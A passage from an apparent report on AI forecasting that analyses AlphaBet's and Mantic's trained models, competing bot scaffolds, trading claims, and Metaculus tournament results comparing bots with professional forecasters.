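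| Reader | Untrained model's articles | AlphaBet's articles | No articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.725 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.763 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.702 | 0.686 | 0.801 |
| AlphaBet | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.765 |

Every reader forecast better with AlphaBet's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Two of the readers come from other companies and had no part in the training, so the articles were more useful in general, not just to AlphaBet. The gain from better forecasting was larger, with AlphaBet beating the untrained model by 0.058 to 0.060 when both had the same articles.

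A good part of the reporting gain has little to do with reading the news, since AlphaBet was also 0.035 better than the untrained model when neither had any articles. The untrained model's score of 0.801 in that condition is worse than the score from giving all outcomes equal probabilities, which suggests that it was overconfident and that training corrected this. As with earlier systems, a simple adjustment to the untrained model's probabilities might have achieved some of the same improvement. The remaining 0.025 or so of the reporting gain is better evidence that AlphaBet learned to weigh articles.

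The two measured gains also fall short of the whole improvement. In the swap experiment, the score improved by 0.074 from the untrained model reading its own articles to AlphaBet reading its own, but in the main test it improved by 0.105. One likely reason is that the main test gave unusable answers the worst possible score of 2, while the swap experiment counted them as equal probabilities. If about one in forty of the untrained model's answers had been unusable, this would account for nearly all of the difference. The untrained model may also judge evidence less well at the end of a long search than when it receives the articles in a list.

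Learning to search contributed only about a fifth of the measured gain, but the test gave it little opportunity to help. The researchers had kept only events for which an automatic set of searches found enough evidence, so the important articles were not especially hard to find. Learning to search may help more on obscure questions.

### Several dates, one outcome

Earlier methods mostly trained on one forecast per event. AlphaBet's training uses almost four per event, all scored against the same outcome. This is valid because a proper score rewards the right probability given what was known at the time. Suppose that in March a trade agreement has a 50% chance of being signed, and by April the news has raised this to 80% or lowered it to 20%. Over many such agreements, forecasting 50% in March and then 80% or 20% in April, depending on the news, earns the best average score, even though each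 agreement is either signed or not.

The extra dates give the model something new to learn from, because it has to search different news and reach a different probability. It also learns how much confidence is reasonable with a month to go and with three days to go.

But the luck in the outcome affects all the dates together. If an agreement is signed against the odds, the outcome rewards a model for forecasting too high in March and again in April. In the example, the surprise relative to the March forecast has a correlation of 0.8 with the surprise relative to the April forecast. A model that overestimates every such agreement by ten points therefore gets nearly the same misleading feedback twice, and the only way to average it out is to train on more agreements. AlphaBet has 3,965 tasks but only 1,028 outcomes. Ye and colleagues account for this in their statistics by resampling whole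 events, so their confidence intervals are based on 230 test events rather than 797 forecasts.

To find out whether the extra dates help, they trained another version on the same 1,028 events with one date per event, split evenly among early, middle and late in the event's life. This version scored 0.668, so training on one date per event produced 0.063 of the total improvement, and the additional dates produced the other 0.042 without any new outcomes. This is useful for a method that must wait for events to resolve or has few events after the model's knowledge cutoff.

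The one-date version may have done worse partly because of repetition, which Turtel and colleagues had found harmful. Both versions used the same number of attempts per training step, so the one-date version trained on each task almost four times as often. Ye and colleagues limited the risk from repetition by using separate validation events to choose the saved copy of each model. A third version, trained on 3,965 different events with one date each, would have shown how much more a new outcome helps than another date for the same event.

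The benefit of the extra dates was greatest for early forecasts:

| Time until the event closed | Improvement over training on one date |
|---|---|
| More than 14 days | 0.072 |
| 7 to 14 days | 0.051 |
| 3 to 7 days | 0.035 |
| Less than 3 days | 0.017 |

Shortly before a question closes, the news has often nearly settled it, so better judgment can add less. The one-date version also had less practice with early forecasts, since only a third of its events supplied one. These horizons are still short by the standards of human forecasting tournaments. The median in training was eight days, so the result gives little evidence about questions that take a year to resolve.

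### Why the notebook did not help

The version with the notebook scored 0.630, and the version without it scored 0.626. The difference is far too small to show that the notebook did harm, but the notebook made each training step take 2.3 times as long without improving the score. Neither version used a notebook when tested on FutureX, so the lower score there reflects only how the model had been trained.

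Ye and colleagues suggest that the reward is the cause, because each date's score applies only to what the agent wrote on that date. If the agent notes in March that a court will rule in May, the note may greatly improve the May forecast, but training reinforces it only if the March forecast scored well. Training would equally reinforce careless notes written alongside a lucky March forecast. Giving the notes credit for later forecasts would address this, but they leave that to future work. Chai and colleagues' judge does grade an agent's notes, but their agent carries notes between stages of a single forecast, not from one date to the next.

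The reward can't be the whole explanation, because notebooks didn't reliably help untrained models either. In *Forecast-Dojo*, 12 models forecast the test events with and without a notebook, which improved the Brier scores of six of them and worsened the other six. A simpler reason may be that old articles stay in the archive. An agent without notes can find the March articles again in May, so the notebook saves it work but adds no information. The costs fit this account. For the five commercial models, a notebook reduced the cost per forecast by 8% to 33%, and GPT-5.5's fell from $5.85 to $3.90. Notes might improve accuracy more if the agent's budget were too small to repeat its research.

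### The distance to the market

Polymarket's prices on the same dates had a Brier score of 0.498, and the market's favourite was correct 64.5% of the time. Training closed about 45% of the Brier-score gap between GLM-4.5-Air and the market, leaving AlphaBet 0.128 behind. On the log score, AlphaBet trailed the market by 0.40 on average, down from 0.73 before training. This means that AlphaBet typically gave the outcome that occurred about two thirds of the probability that the market did, up from about half before training.

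Stronger general models come closer to the market without any forecasting training. In *Forecast-Dojo*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.546 on these events with a notebook and twice AlphaBet's limit on tool calls. That study treats unusable answers more leniently, but the model gave too few of them in this condition for this to affect its score much. None of the 12 models tested there matched the market. AlphaBet's training therefore made a mid-sized model much better, but still not as good as the leading models. Ye and colleagues did not test whether the same training would improve a leading model as much.

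Traders can use sources that the archive lacks, including sports data, social media and news in other languages, which gives the market an advantage that better judgment can't remove. The market's lead also grows as events unfold. Between the first and last thirds of an event's life, the average Brier score of the 12 models improved from 0.670 to 0.606 when they searched without a notebook, while the market's improved from 0.597 to 0.438. The lead may grow because traders have information that the agents can't find, or because the agents are slow to change their forecasts when the news changes. The swap experiment can't separate these explanations, since all its readers used articles from the same archive.

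## Mantic's trained model and what other competing systems are made of

A team that wants to compete with human forecasters can train its own model, as AlphaBet's developers did, or build a better scaffold around someone else's. Early entrants mostly chose the scaffold. Metaculus surveyed developers after its late 2024 tournament for forecasting bots, and of the 13 respondents whose bots had positive scores, only one had done any fine-tuning.

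Mantic, a British start-up with a strong tournament record, has since trained the part of its system that makes the final forecast. Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and others at Mantic describe the training in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, which Thinking Machines published in March 2026. The tournament successes they cite came earlier, from commercial models that Mantic had not trained. Mantic sells forecasts and Thinking Machines runs the training service it used, so both companies have an interest in a good result.

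### Training one part of a working system

Mantic's system has two phases. In the first, research agents gather evidence. For example, to help forecast whether the United States would attack Venezuela before 2026, they would look for news of a military build-up in the Caribbean, statements by President Trump and reports on Venezuela's economy. In the second, a separate model called the predictor, the only part of the system that Mantic trained, makes the forecast from a summary of the research.

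The predictor does not state a probability directly. It describes several scenarios, giving each a weight and a curve for when the event might happen, and a program combines them. Suppose 60 days remain. The predictor gives a weight of 0.3 to a scenario in which an attack is being prepared and would come after 60 days on average, and 0.7 to one in which it would take 3,000 days on average. With a constant daily risk in each scenario, the probability of an attack before the deadline is

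0.3 × (1 − e^(−60/60)) + 0.7 × (1 − e^(−60/3000)) ≈ 0.20.

The same curves give a probability of 12 or 13% for a deadline in 30 days. With these curves, a later deadline can never get a lower probability than an earlier one. Models can make that mistake when they answer each question separately.

Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B as its predictor, the same open model that Turtel and colleagues used to compare scoring rules. Mantic generated about 10,000 questions on whether an event would happen before a given date. It ran the research phase once for each question and stored the results, so the model was not trained to search. The reward was the Brier score, and GRPO compared the rewards of eight rollouts per question without dividing by their standard deviation. Mantic found training less stable with the log score, possibly because that score has no lower limit. Turtel and colleagues, who capped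 the probabilities, found little difference between the two scores.

### Seven points, and where they came from

Mantic tested the predictor on yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus's Baseline score is 0 for answering 50% every time and 100 for perfect foresight. Always answering 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved to "yes" in the previous quarter, would have scored 22.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 38.6 before training and 45.8 afterwards, slightly more than Google's Gemini 3 Pro. This means the typical probability it gave to the actual outcome rose from about 65% to 69%.

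The stored research and scenario tools mattered at least as much as training. Without them, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model had scored with them. They therefore added more than 3 points before training and more than 7 after it. Training also seems to work better when the prompt contains evidence, although Mantic did not test the research and the tools separately.

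One weakness is that the test quarter falls in the middle of the period covered by the training questions, August 2024 to December 2025. Training could therefore teach the model about later events. Lightning Rod Labs avoided this risk by dating every test forecast after the last training question had resolved. For example, research for an October 2025 question might mention a "former minister" and so help with a test question on whether she would resign by June. The commercial models, by contrast, had knowledge cutoffs before the tournament began. Reinforcement learning updates a model on its own responses, not on the articles it reads, which limits how much it could learn this way. But Mantic describes no step to exclude later training questions, so some of the 7 points may come from knowledge of later events.

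Even if the result is taken at face value, Mantic's model only tied with the general models of late 2025. A developer already using Gemini 3 Pro would gain almost nothing by switching to it. Metaculus (2026), reviewing this and earlier experiments, concludes that fine-tuned open models have at best matched the leading commercial ones. Whether the same training would improve a leading model remains unknown, because outsiders would need the owner's cooperation to test this.

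### A different opinion in the ensemble

Mantic's model may be more useful in combination with others. If two models forecast *a* and *b*, the Brier score of their average is

average of the two Brier scores − (*a* − *b*)²/4.

Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.8 average to 0.7, which scores 0.01 better than the two do on average, whatever the outcome. Combining two models that always agree doesn't improve the score, so a model that is as accurate as the others but disagrees with them is valuable.

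Mantic found that the best combination of five forecasts was two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made similar forecasts and could be replaced by other models with little loss in performance. Removing Grok 4 hurt performance most, followed by removing the trained model.

These weights appear to be the ones that worked best on the test questions themselves, so they would probably do less well on new questions. Hindsight is also a concern, because a model that had learned some later facts would also look accurate and unlike its rivals. In May 2026, Metaculus noted that Mantic had not yet used this combination in live forecasting.

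### What rival makers disclose

Most public descriptions of competing systems come from their makers or investors, who have reasons to keep some details secret and to advertise others.

GreeneiBot2 won Metaculus's bot tournament in spring 2026. According to its maker's account, relayed in Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, the bot runs several research services at once. AskNews supplies news, Perplexity and GPT-5 search the web, and another component takes screenshots of the pages that will settle a question and has a model read them. The bot then collects several forecasts from off-the-shelf models, checks that they follow the site's rules and combines them. The maker doesn't mention training a model, and Metaculus doesn't claim that any part of the design explains the win.

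Cassi led the ForecastBench tournament ranking in July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi gathers evidence through sub-questions, searches and filtering, much as Halawi and colleagues' system did. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast instead of taking an average. The institute does not mention a fine-tuned model in its description.

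Torchcast told the Forecasting Research Institute that its agents combine models it has trained itself with commercial ones, but it did not disclose how it trained them or how much they contribute. Lightning Rod Labs says that its trained model, Foresight v3, runs on a single graphics processor and that only Google's Gemini ranks above it among the big developers' entries on ForecastBench. If so, the main benefit of training may be a low running cost.

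Preseen's methods are less clear. Agarwal (2026) explains in *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* why his firm led Preseen's first investment round. He describes separate agents that work from primary records, a step that reconciles their estimates, and programs that collect satellite images, procurement records and diplomatic flight patterns. He also writes that every resolved forecast becomes a training example. This could mean reinforcement learning, but it could equally mean that Preseen uses past results to adjust its prompts or correct its probabilities.

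FutureSearch has published the code for one of its systems, a tool for finding mispriced markets on Kalshi. The tool involves no model training. Six research agents investigate each question, covering the current situation, past frequencies, the main factors, expert opinion, and the best case for "yes" and for "no". Gemini makes one forecast from the results and Anthropic's Claude Opus makes two, and the system takes the median. FutureSearch says each question costs about $0.60.

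Developers can use outcomes to improve a forecasting system without training its model. The Hindustan Times reported in September 2026 that start-ups give their bots snapshots of old data and rerun past questions to see which instructions and sources would have worked better. The developers use the scores to change the scaffold, not the model's weights.

### How much a scaffold is worth

Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In its autumn 2025 tournament, the top five bots built on GPT-5 beat a plain GPT-5 bot by 5 to 11 points per question. The plain bot searched for news, used one fixed prompt and combined five forecasts. Leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so their lead equals roughly 6 to 12 months of progress.

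The points are peer scores, which measure how much better a forecaster's log score is than those of the other entrants. Mantic's gain of 7.2 Baseline points equals about 5 points on this scale, because the Baseline score uses a different logarithm. Training a mid-sized model thus improved its score by about as much as the weakest of those five scaffolds did. The comparison is rough, since the questions differ and a weaker model is easier to improve.

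The nine-month figure is also probably too high for a typical good scaffold, because Metaculus measured the five best-performing bots, and some of their lead would have been luck. Metaculus' *FutureEval* adds that the estimate applies "only on top of the right model", since better prompts could not raise a weaker model to the level of a leading one. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that several people in the field said nine months was now an underestimate.

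Views on scaffolding have changed quickly. In mid-2025, one of Metaculus's plain bots finished second, and Metaculus concluded that the model mattered more than the scaffold. By spring 2026, its best plain bot had fallen to 18th. Better scaffolds could explain the drop, but so could newer models. Nine of the ten leading makers who answered the survey were using GPT-5.4 by then, while the best plain bot still ran on GPT-5.1. Metaculus kept its own bots unchanged all season but let other entrants upgrade theirs.

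Metaculus can make some controlled comparisons with the plain bots by changing one thing at a time. It ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. GPT-5.1 gained almost 7 points from reasoning for longer, as much as a good scaffold adds.

### What went with success

Metaculus's surveys of bot makers cover many more practices but yield only correlations. The correlation coefficient *r* runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The autumn survey had 39 respondents, and the spring figures cover up to 42 bots.

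| Practice | *r* with score, autumn 2025 | *r* with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Limiting how extreme a forecast can be | 0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating past frequencies explicitly | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |
| More development time | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The correlations changed so much between seasons that a bot maker could not safely rely on any of them. In spring, using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast had the strongest correlation, at 0.42, followed by checking similar questions or markets and collecting text directly from web pages. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* tested 33 features. Four passed the usual threshold for significance, though chance alone would produce one or two, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

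Even a stable correlation would not show causation, because makers with more money can afford both newer models and more searches. Successful makers are also overrepresented, since prize winners had to answer the survey and others did not. The 33 features did not include whether the maker had trained a model, so the spring survey provides no estimate of what training adds.

Metaculus compared search services by running eleven bots on the same DeepSeek model with different search set-ups. The bot using Perplexity had the highest average score, 3.47 points, followed by the one using AskNews at 3.23, with margins of error of several points. Metaculus concludes that no provider is clearly better than another. Three set-ups did look worse than AskNews, but the bot with no search did not clearly differ from the AskNews bot, which suggests that the experiment was too small to detect even large benefits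 from search.

Metaculus has better evidence for a very simple form of outcome training called Platt scaling, which corrects a bot's forecasts without changing the model. It fits two numbers, α and β, to resolved questions and replaces each probability *p* with a new one, *p*′:

ln(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) = α + β ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

Platt scaling with α at 0 and β at 0.7 changes a forecast of 0.9 to 0.82. Metaculus found that this correction improved the Brier score of bots' forecasts on yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025 by 0.016. That gain would be overstated if Metaculus fitted and tested the correction on the same questions. Still, it is not far below the 0.021 that Turtel and colleagues gained from full reinforcement learning on a different set of questions. Xu and colleagues want researchers to compare reinforcement learning with external calibrators such as Platt scaling.

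Jeffrey Liang, an independent developer, won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 with a bot that he estimates took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. According to the Hindustan Times, he beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

### Profits from trading

The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. Agarwal says he did this before Preseen was a company. The trading record is striking evidence for AI forecasters, but the phrase "AI tools" leaves it unclear how many of the decisions were Summer's own.

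The public heard about this record because it was exceptional, whereas accounts that lost their $35 attract no attention. The Hindustan Times calls Summer's return the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. If prices were exactly right and trading cost nothing, every strategy would break even on average, so none could have more than about a 1 in 55,000 chance of multiplying a stake 55,000 times. If a million people tried, about 18 could succeed by luck. Few people gamble that way, so luck probably helped Summer but is unlikely to explain the whole profit. CBS News' *Betting companies cap winners, reward losers* cites a study that found the top 1% of traders on Polymarket take more than three quarters of all gains.

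A trader can also make money without better judgment. Suppose a court ruling raises the chance of an event from 40% to 70%. A program that reads the ruling first can buy shares for 40 cents that will soon sell for 70, even if every other trader would reach the same estimate minutes later. Covering more markets also helps. A program that checks 500 markets a week can earn a hundred times as much as an equally accurate person who checks five. Astral Codex Ten gives this as one reason why bots that don't clearly beat the best human forecasters can still make large profits. The Kalshi trader said he couldn't repeat his result because his AI had already made the easy profits and others with similar systems were now competing for the rest.

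Some trading strategies hardly depend on forecasting. The traders in Kalshi's *These Two College Students 100xed Their Initial Investment* explain that they mostly act as market makers, standing ready to trade with whoever wants to buy or sell. When they bet on their own opinions, they are often wrong and sometimes lose heavily.

FutureSearch's record is more modest. Its Kalshi portfolio started at $100,000 in June 2026 and had gained 6% by early September, which is too short a period to rule out luck. The company also chooses where to bet, and its published tool screens out sports, cryptocurrency and questions whose answers insiders may know. This is sensible for a trader, but a profit then shows an advantage only in the markets it selected, whereas a tournament scores every entrant on the same questions.

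## Metaculus tournaments: bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus has run tournaments for forecasting bots since 2024, first as the AI Benchmarking series and now as FutureEval. In most seasons, Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus pays to serve as its human benchmark, have answered some of the same questions. All the questions are about future events, which rules out leakage. According to Metaculus (2026), FutureEval also includes a continuous leaderboard of AI models that all use one standard prompt.

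### A new question every two hours

The spring 2026 tournament ran from January 7 to April 15, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. A new question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes.

Ten Pros answered 99 of these questions, which Metaculus drew at random from each week's batch. They had three days to answer each question, and the bots forecast during the last 90 minutes. Metaculus kept the Pros' tournament private so that no bot could copy their forecasts. The Pros could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, whereas each bot worked alone.

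The main comparison is between a team of ten Pros and a team of ten bots. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions that the Pros had not answered and took the top ten. Picking the bots with the best scores on the 99 shared questions would have favoured the bots, because some would have made the team through luck on those questions. Metaculus has used this rule since early 2025 and chose the two 2024 bot teams by a more complicated method. The Pros had also qualified on other questions, through their past records on the site.

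Metaculus then combines each team's forecasts into one. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the median, which for ten forecasts is halfway between the fifth and the sixth, so a single bot that misreads the question and answers 99% has little effect. For a multiple-choice question, it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For a numeric question, each forecaster submits a curve showing how likely each value is, and Metaculus averages the curves.

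### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

The head-to-head score compares two forecasters, or two teams, on one question. If the bot team gave probability *b* to the outcome that occurred and the Pro team gave it probability *h*, the bot team's score is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(*b*/*h*).

This is the difference between their log scores, multiplied by 100. Zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. On a numeric question, *b* and *h* are the heights of the two curves at the actual value.

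Suppose the bots give an event a 60% chance and the Pros give it 75%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22. If it does not, they score 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = +47. If the Pros are right that the chance is 75%, the bots lose an average of 5 points per question like this.

The peer score is the average of a forecaster's head-to-head scores against every other entrant, so the peer scores on a question add up to zero. The bot tournaments use the "spot" version, which counts only the forecasts standing when the question closes. They rank bots by the sum of these scores, because a bot that answers only a few questions can get a high average by luck.

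The bot team's average head-to-head score of −20.03 converts to a probability ratio of e^(−0.2003), or about 0.82. This means that, on geometric average across questions, the bot team gave the outcome that occurred 82% of the probability that the Pro team gave it.

### Six comparisons

The last column of the table shows what each score means for an outcome to which the Pros gave 60%.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | Bots' probability when the Pros gave 60% |
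|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | 60% |

The comparison used 96 questions in the first quarter of 2025, 93 in the second and 99 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer score, and the approximate interval in the table is calculated from it.

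The Pros outscored the bots in every season, but their lead nearly disappeared between mid-2025 and spring 2026. Before that, the bots had shown no clear progress. Metaculus notes that the intervals for the first four seasons overlap so much that the true score could have been −15 in all four.

The bots were nevertheless improving during that first year. Metaculus entered a plain bot based on GPT-4o every quarter, which gives a rough fixed standard. It placed 4th of 55, 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96 in successive quarters. The evidence is weak because the bot's prompt and model changed slightly over the year, and ranks depend on who enters. The Pros may have improved as well. Those Metaculus asked gave more credit to learning to work as a team than to AI tools. They did have AI tools for their research, however, so the human benchmark partly measures humans assisted by AI.

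The bots' score rose by almost 19 points in spring 2026, about four times the standard error of the difference, which is too large to be luck. A change in the mix of questions explains little of the rise. Multiple-choice questions, on which the bots had been weakest, fell from 18% of the comparison in the second quarter of 2025 to 9% in spring 2026. Reweighting the 2025 scores on each type of question to the spring mix only changes the bots' score from −20 to about −18.7.

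The bots' and the Pros' forecasts also became more alike, and large disagreements in either direction became much rarer. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of the score on a single question fell from about 42 points to 18.

Few people expected the gap to close so soon. In September 2025, Metaculus chief executive Deger Turan estimated that AI would match top human forecasters by 2029, according to The News International's *British AI startup wins human vs AI competition* (2025). By February 2026, the projection was mid-2027 for single models with a standard prompt. *AI Forecasting in 2026* puts the best of these models about 16 peer-score points behind the Pros as of May. The bot team does better because its members use scaffolds and Metaculus combines ten bots.

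### Why a small gap is not a tie

The spring result has a one-sided p-value of 0.247. If the two teams were equally good, the Pros would still lead by 1.25 points or more in about a quarter of such tournaments. The result is therefore compatible with equal skill, but also with either team being better. The interval ranges from the bots giving actual outcomes about 5% less probability than the Pros did to giving them about 2% more.

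A test on 99 questions would also miss many real differences. If the Pros were truly better by 3 points per question, a tournament this noisy would show a significant lead only about half the time. A non-significant difference can therefore be misleading. The interval for the fourth quarter of 2024 included zero, yet the Pros won decisively in both of the following quarters.

To show that the teams are practically equal, Metaculus would have to choose a margin in advance, such as one point either way, and find that the whole interval lies within it. With the spread of scores in spring, narrowing the interval to one point on each side would take about 1,300 questions, or 13 seasons. The calculations for FutureWorld's training also showed that telling two good forecasters apart takes many outcomes.

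The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is almost twice as wide. Wilson finds no significant change between the two seasons (p = 0.784). Assuming the true gap was the same in both, the combined score is about −1.0, with an interval from −4.1 to 2.1, so it is still unclear which team is better.

In spring, the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, which would be very unlikely if each team had an even chance on each one. The bots still scored nearly as well overall because many of their wins were larger. As with the ranked pairs used in DPO, an overconfident forecaster can come closer to the outcome on most questions and lose heavily on the rest, so this pattern does not show that the Pros judged the evidence better.

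### Individuals, teams and crowds of bots

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and the bots individually on the shared questions. In the first two quarters of 2025, all ten Pros finished above every bot. In spring 2026, Pros took nine of the top ten places. GreeneiBot2, which also won the bot tournament, came tenth, and Preseen's bot Atlas came eleventh, just ahead of the lowest-ranked Pro. By summer, Pros held the top four places and six of the top ten.

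Luck affects these rankings more than it affects the team comparison, because with so many bots, a few will score well by chance. The rankings also depend on how many questions each bot answers. Another Preseen bot, Chestnut, averaged 23.2 points per question in spring, which would have put it fifth, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th on total points.

The bot team almost matched the Pro team even though nearly every Pro beat every bot, probably in part because the Pros could read each other's forecasts. Each Pro's individual score already benefits from nine colleagues, so taking the median of the ten adds less. The bots worked separately, so combining their forecasts cancels more of their individual errors. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. The scores are too noisy to show which of these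 team sizes is best.

Much larger teams did worse. In spring, the score fell as the team grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at around 50 bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. The larger team's score means it gave actual outcomes about 11% less probability than the Pros did. Most of the additional bots are weaker, and the median moves towards the majority's forecasts. Many are also similar. In spring, Metaculus itself ran 65 bots with the same prompt, so some of their mistakes would coincide instead of cancelling out.

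### Results by type of question

The first two tournaments had only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus added the other types in early 2025, which may partly explain why the bots' scores got worse that year.

| Type of question | First quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −9.8 | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Numeric | −8.7 | −23.2 | +3.5 |
| Multiple choice | −37.5 | −32.9 | −5.0 |

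The multiple-choice figures come from only 24, 17 and 9 questions in the three seasons, and the numeric ones from about 20 in each 2025 quarter. Wilson and Bash, who analysed the first quarter for Metaculus, recommend treating such comparisons as tentative. Still, the bots did worst on multiple-choice questions in all three seasons, and those questions account for much of the early deficit. In the first quarter of 2025, they made up a quarter of the comparison but accounted for about half of the points the bot team lost.

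The bots' lead on numeric questions in spring may be partly due to how forecasters enter their answers. A program can set its probability curve precisely, while a person has to click on a screen. Some bot makers used this precision to put all the probability on whole numbers when fractions were impossible, as with the number of aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. If half of the curve would otherwise lie on fractions, this doubles its height at the true value and adds 100 × ln 2, or about 69 points, to the score without better information about the answer. Metaculus converted the questions where it discovered this into a format with separate whole-number outcomes, which removes the advantage.

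The site also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the permitted range, so the bots' worst forecasts don't lower their scores. The same rule applies to people using the website, but they are less likely to attempt such a forecast.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest that anyone can enter, including bots. It runs for about four months and has about 50 or 60 questions. Entrants can revise their forecasts until a question closes, and the score covers the whole time it is open, so being right early raises the score more than being right only at the end.

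Mantic's system came eighth in the summer 2025 Cup, which had 60 questions. Ben Shindel, a forecaster who finished just ahead of it, told reporters that the best bot had ranked around 300th a year earlier. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and Preseen's system came third.

The summer 2026 Cup ended on September 5 with the first win for an AI system, Jeffrey Liang's bot laertes. Mantic came second, according to CNA's *AI startup Mantic raises $25 million for superhuman forecasting* (2026). Humans took third and fourth place, and the Hindustan Times indicates that FutureSearch's system was fifth.

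Toby Shevlane, Mantic's chief executive, attributes part of his system's success to avoiding herd behaviour. Early in the contest, it gave Abelardo De La Espriella about a 40% chance of winning Colombia's presidential election, while the consensus was about 30%. He won, though one result cannot show that 40% was the better estimate. With that outcome, a forecast of 40% earns 100 × ln(0.40/0.30), or 29 points, against someone who forecast 30%, for as long as both forecasts stand. If De La Espriella had lost, the same forecast would have scored −15.

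### Winning a Cup and beating the Pros

A single question can greatly change a Cup ranking. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reproduces a leaderboard showing that on August 20, laertes led Shindel by 40 points and Mantic was fifth. About two weeks later, Mantic was second, behind laertes.

In the spring bot tournament, GreeneiBot2's peer scores had a standard deviation of about 30 points per question. If Cup scores varied as much, luck would move a total over 50 questions by around 200 points either way, five times laertes's lead in August. Cup scores may vary less because they average over the whole time a question is open, but 50 questions are clearly too few to rank forecasters of similar skill.

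In the Quarterly Cup, a similar contest in early 2025, a single question moved one bot from 34th place to 25th. Metaculus had entered two plain bots, and the question was where the better of them would finish. The bot based on OpenAI's o1 model predicted its own performance much better than the human crowd did.

With hundreds of entrants, the winner is also likely to have been both skilled and lucky. Liang's bot belonged to the ten-bot team in the spring comparison, but it did not make the top 20 when Metaculus ranked bots and Pros individually on the shared questions. It may have improved by summer, but its Cup win is still weaker evidence of its skill than a ranking on questions chosen after the bot had been selected.

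Many Cup entrants forecast on few of the questions. In summer 2025, one of Metaculus's plain bots came 37th of 551 entrants, in the top 7%, but it was also 37th among the 51 who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. In spring 2026, another plain bot came 33rd of 1,130 entrants and 33rd among the 54 who took part regularly. Bots rarely miss a question or stop updating their forecasts. This is an advantage in practical use, but Cup rankings don't separate it from good judgment.

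The human opponents also differ. The Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the winners share a prize of only $5,000. More importantly, a Cup entrant competes against other individuals, while the bot team in FutureEval competes against the combined forecast of ten Pros. Combined forecasts are much harder to beat than individual ones. The median forecast of all Metaculus users has ranked in the site's top ten over every two-year period since 2016, although most of those users would not come close on their own. When Wilson and Bash combined the forecasts of everyone in the Quarterly Cup, this human crowd outscored the ten-bot team by 4.8 points per question, on a small sample of 27 questions.

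Cup entrants can also use the crowd's forecast, which Metaculus reveals some time after a question opens. A bot can start from that forecast and change it only where there is good reason to. In the comparison with the Pros, the bots have no access to the human forecasts.

De Neufville, who works with Preseen, calls the Cups "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", but they do show that AI systems can now compete with committed human forecasters over several months. Taking three of the top five places is harder to attribute to luck than a single win, and five of the top ten entrants on August 20 were AI systems.

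Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* goes further and cites the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". The summer Cup supports this if top performance means the best individual entrants in an open contest. FutureEval's Pros are a higher standard, and no bot team has outscored them in any season. All these contests also end within a few months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, believes people still have an edge on questions that take years to resolve, though competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

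## ForecastBench and the comparison with superforecasters

Metaculus compares bots with its own Pros, but Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* points out that these are not the superforecasters of the Good Judgment Project. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark it has run since 2024. All the questions concern events that are still open, which rules out leakage. In July 2026 the institute announced that the best AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The comparison uses a single set of human forecasts from July 2024, and much of the dispute is about what can be concluded from them.

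### Dataset and market questions

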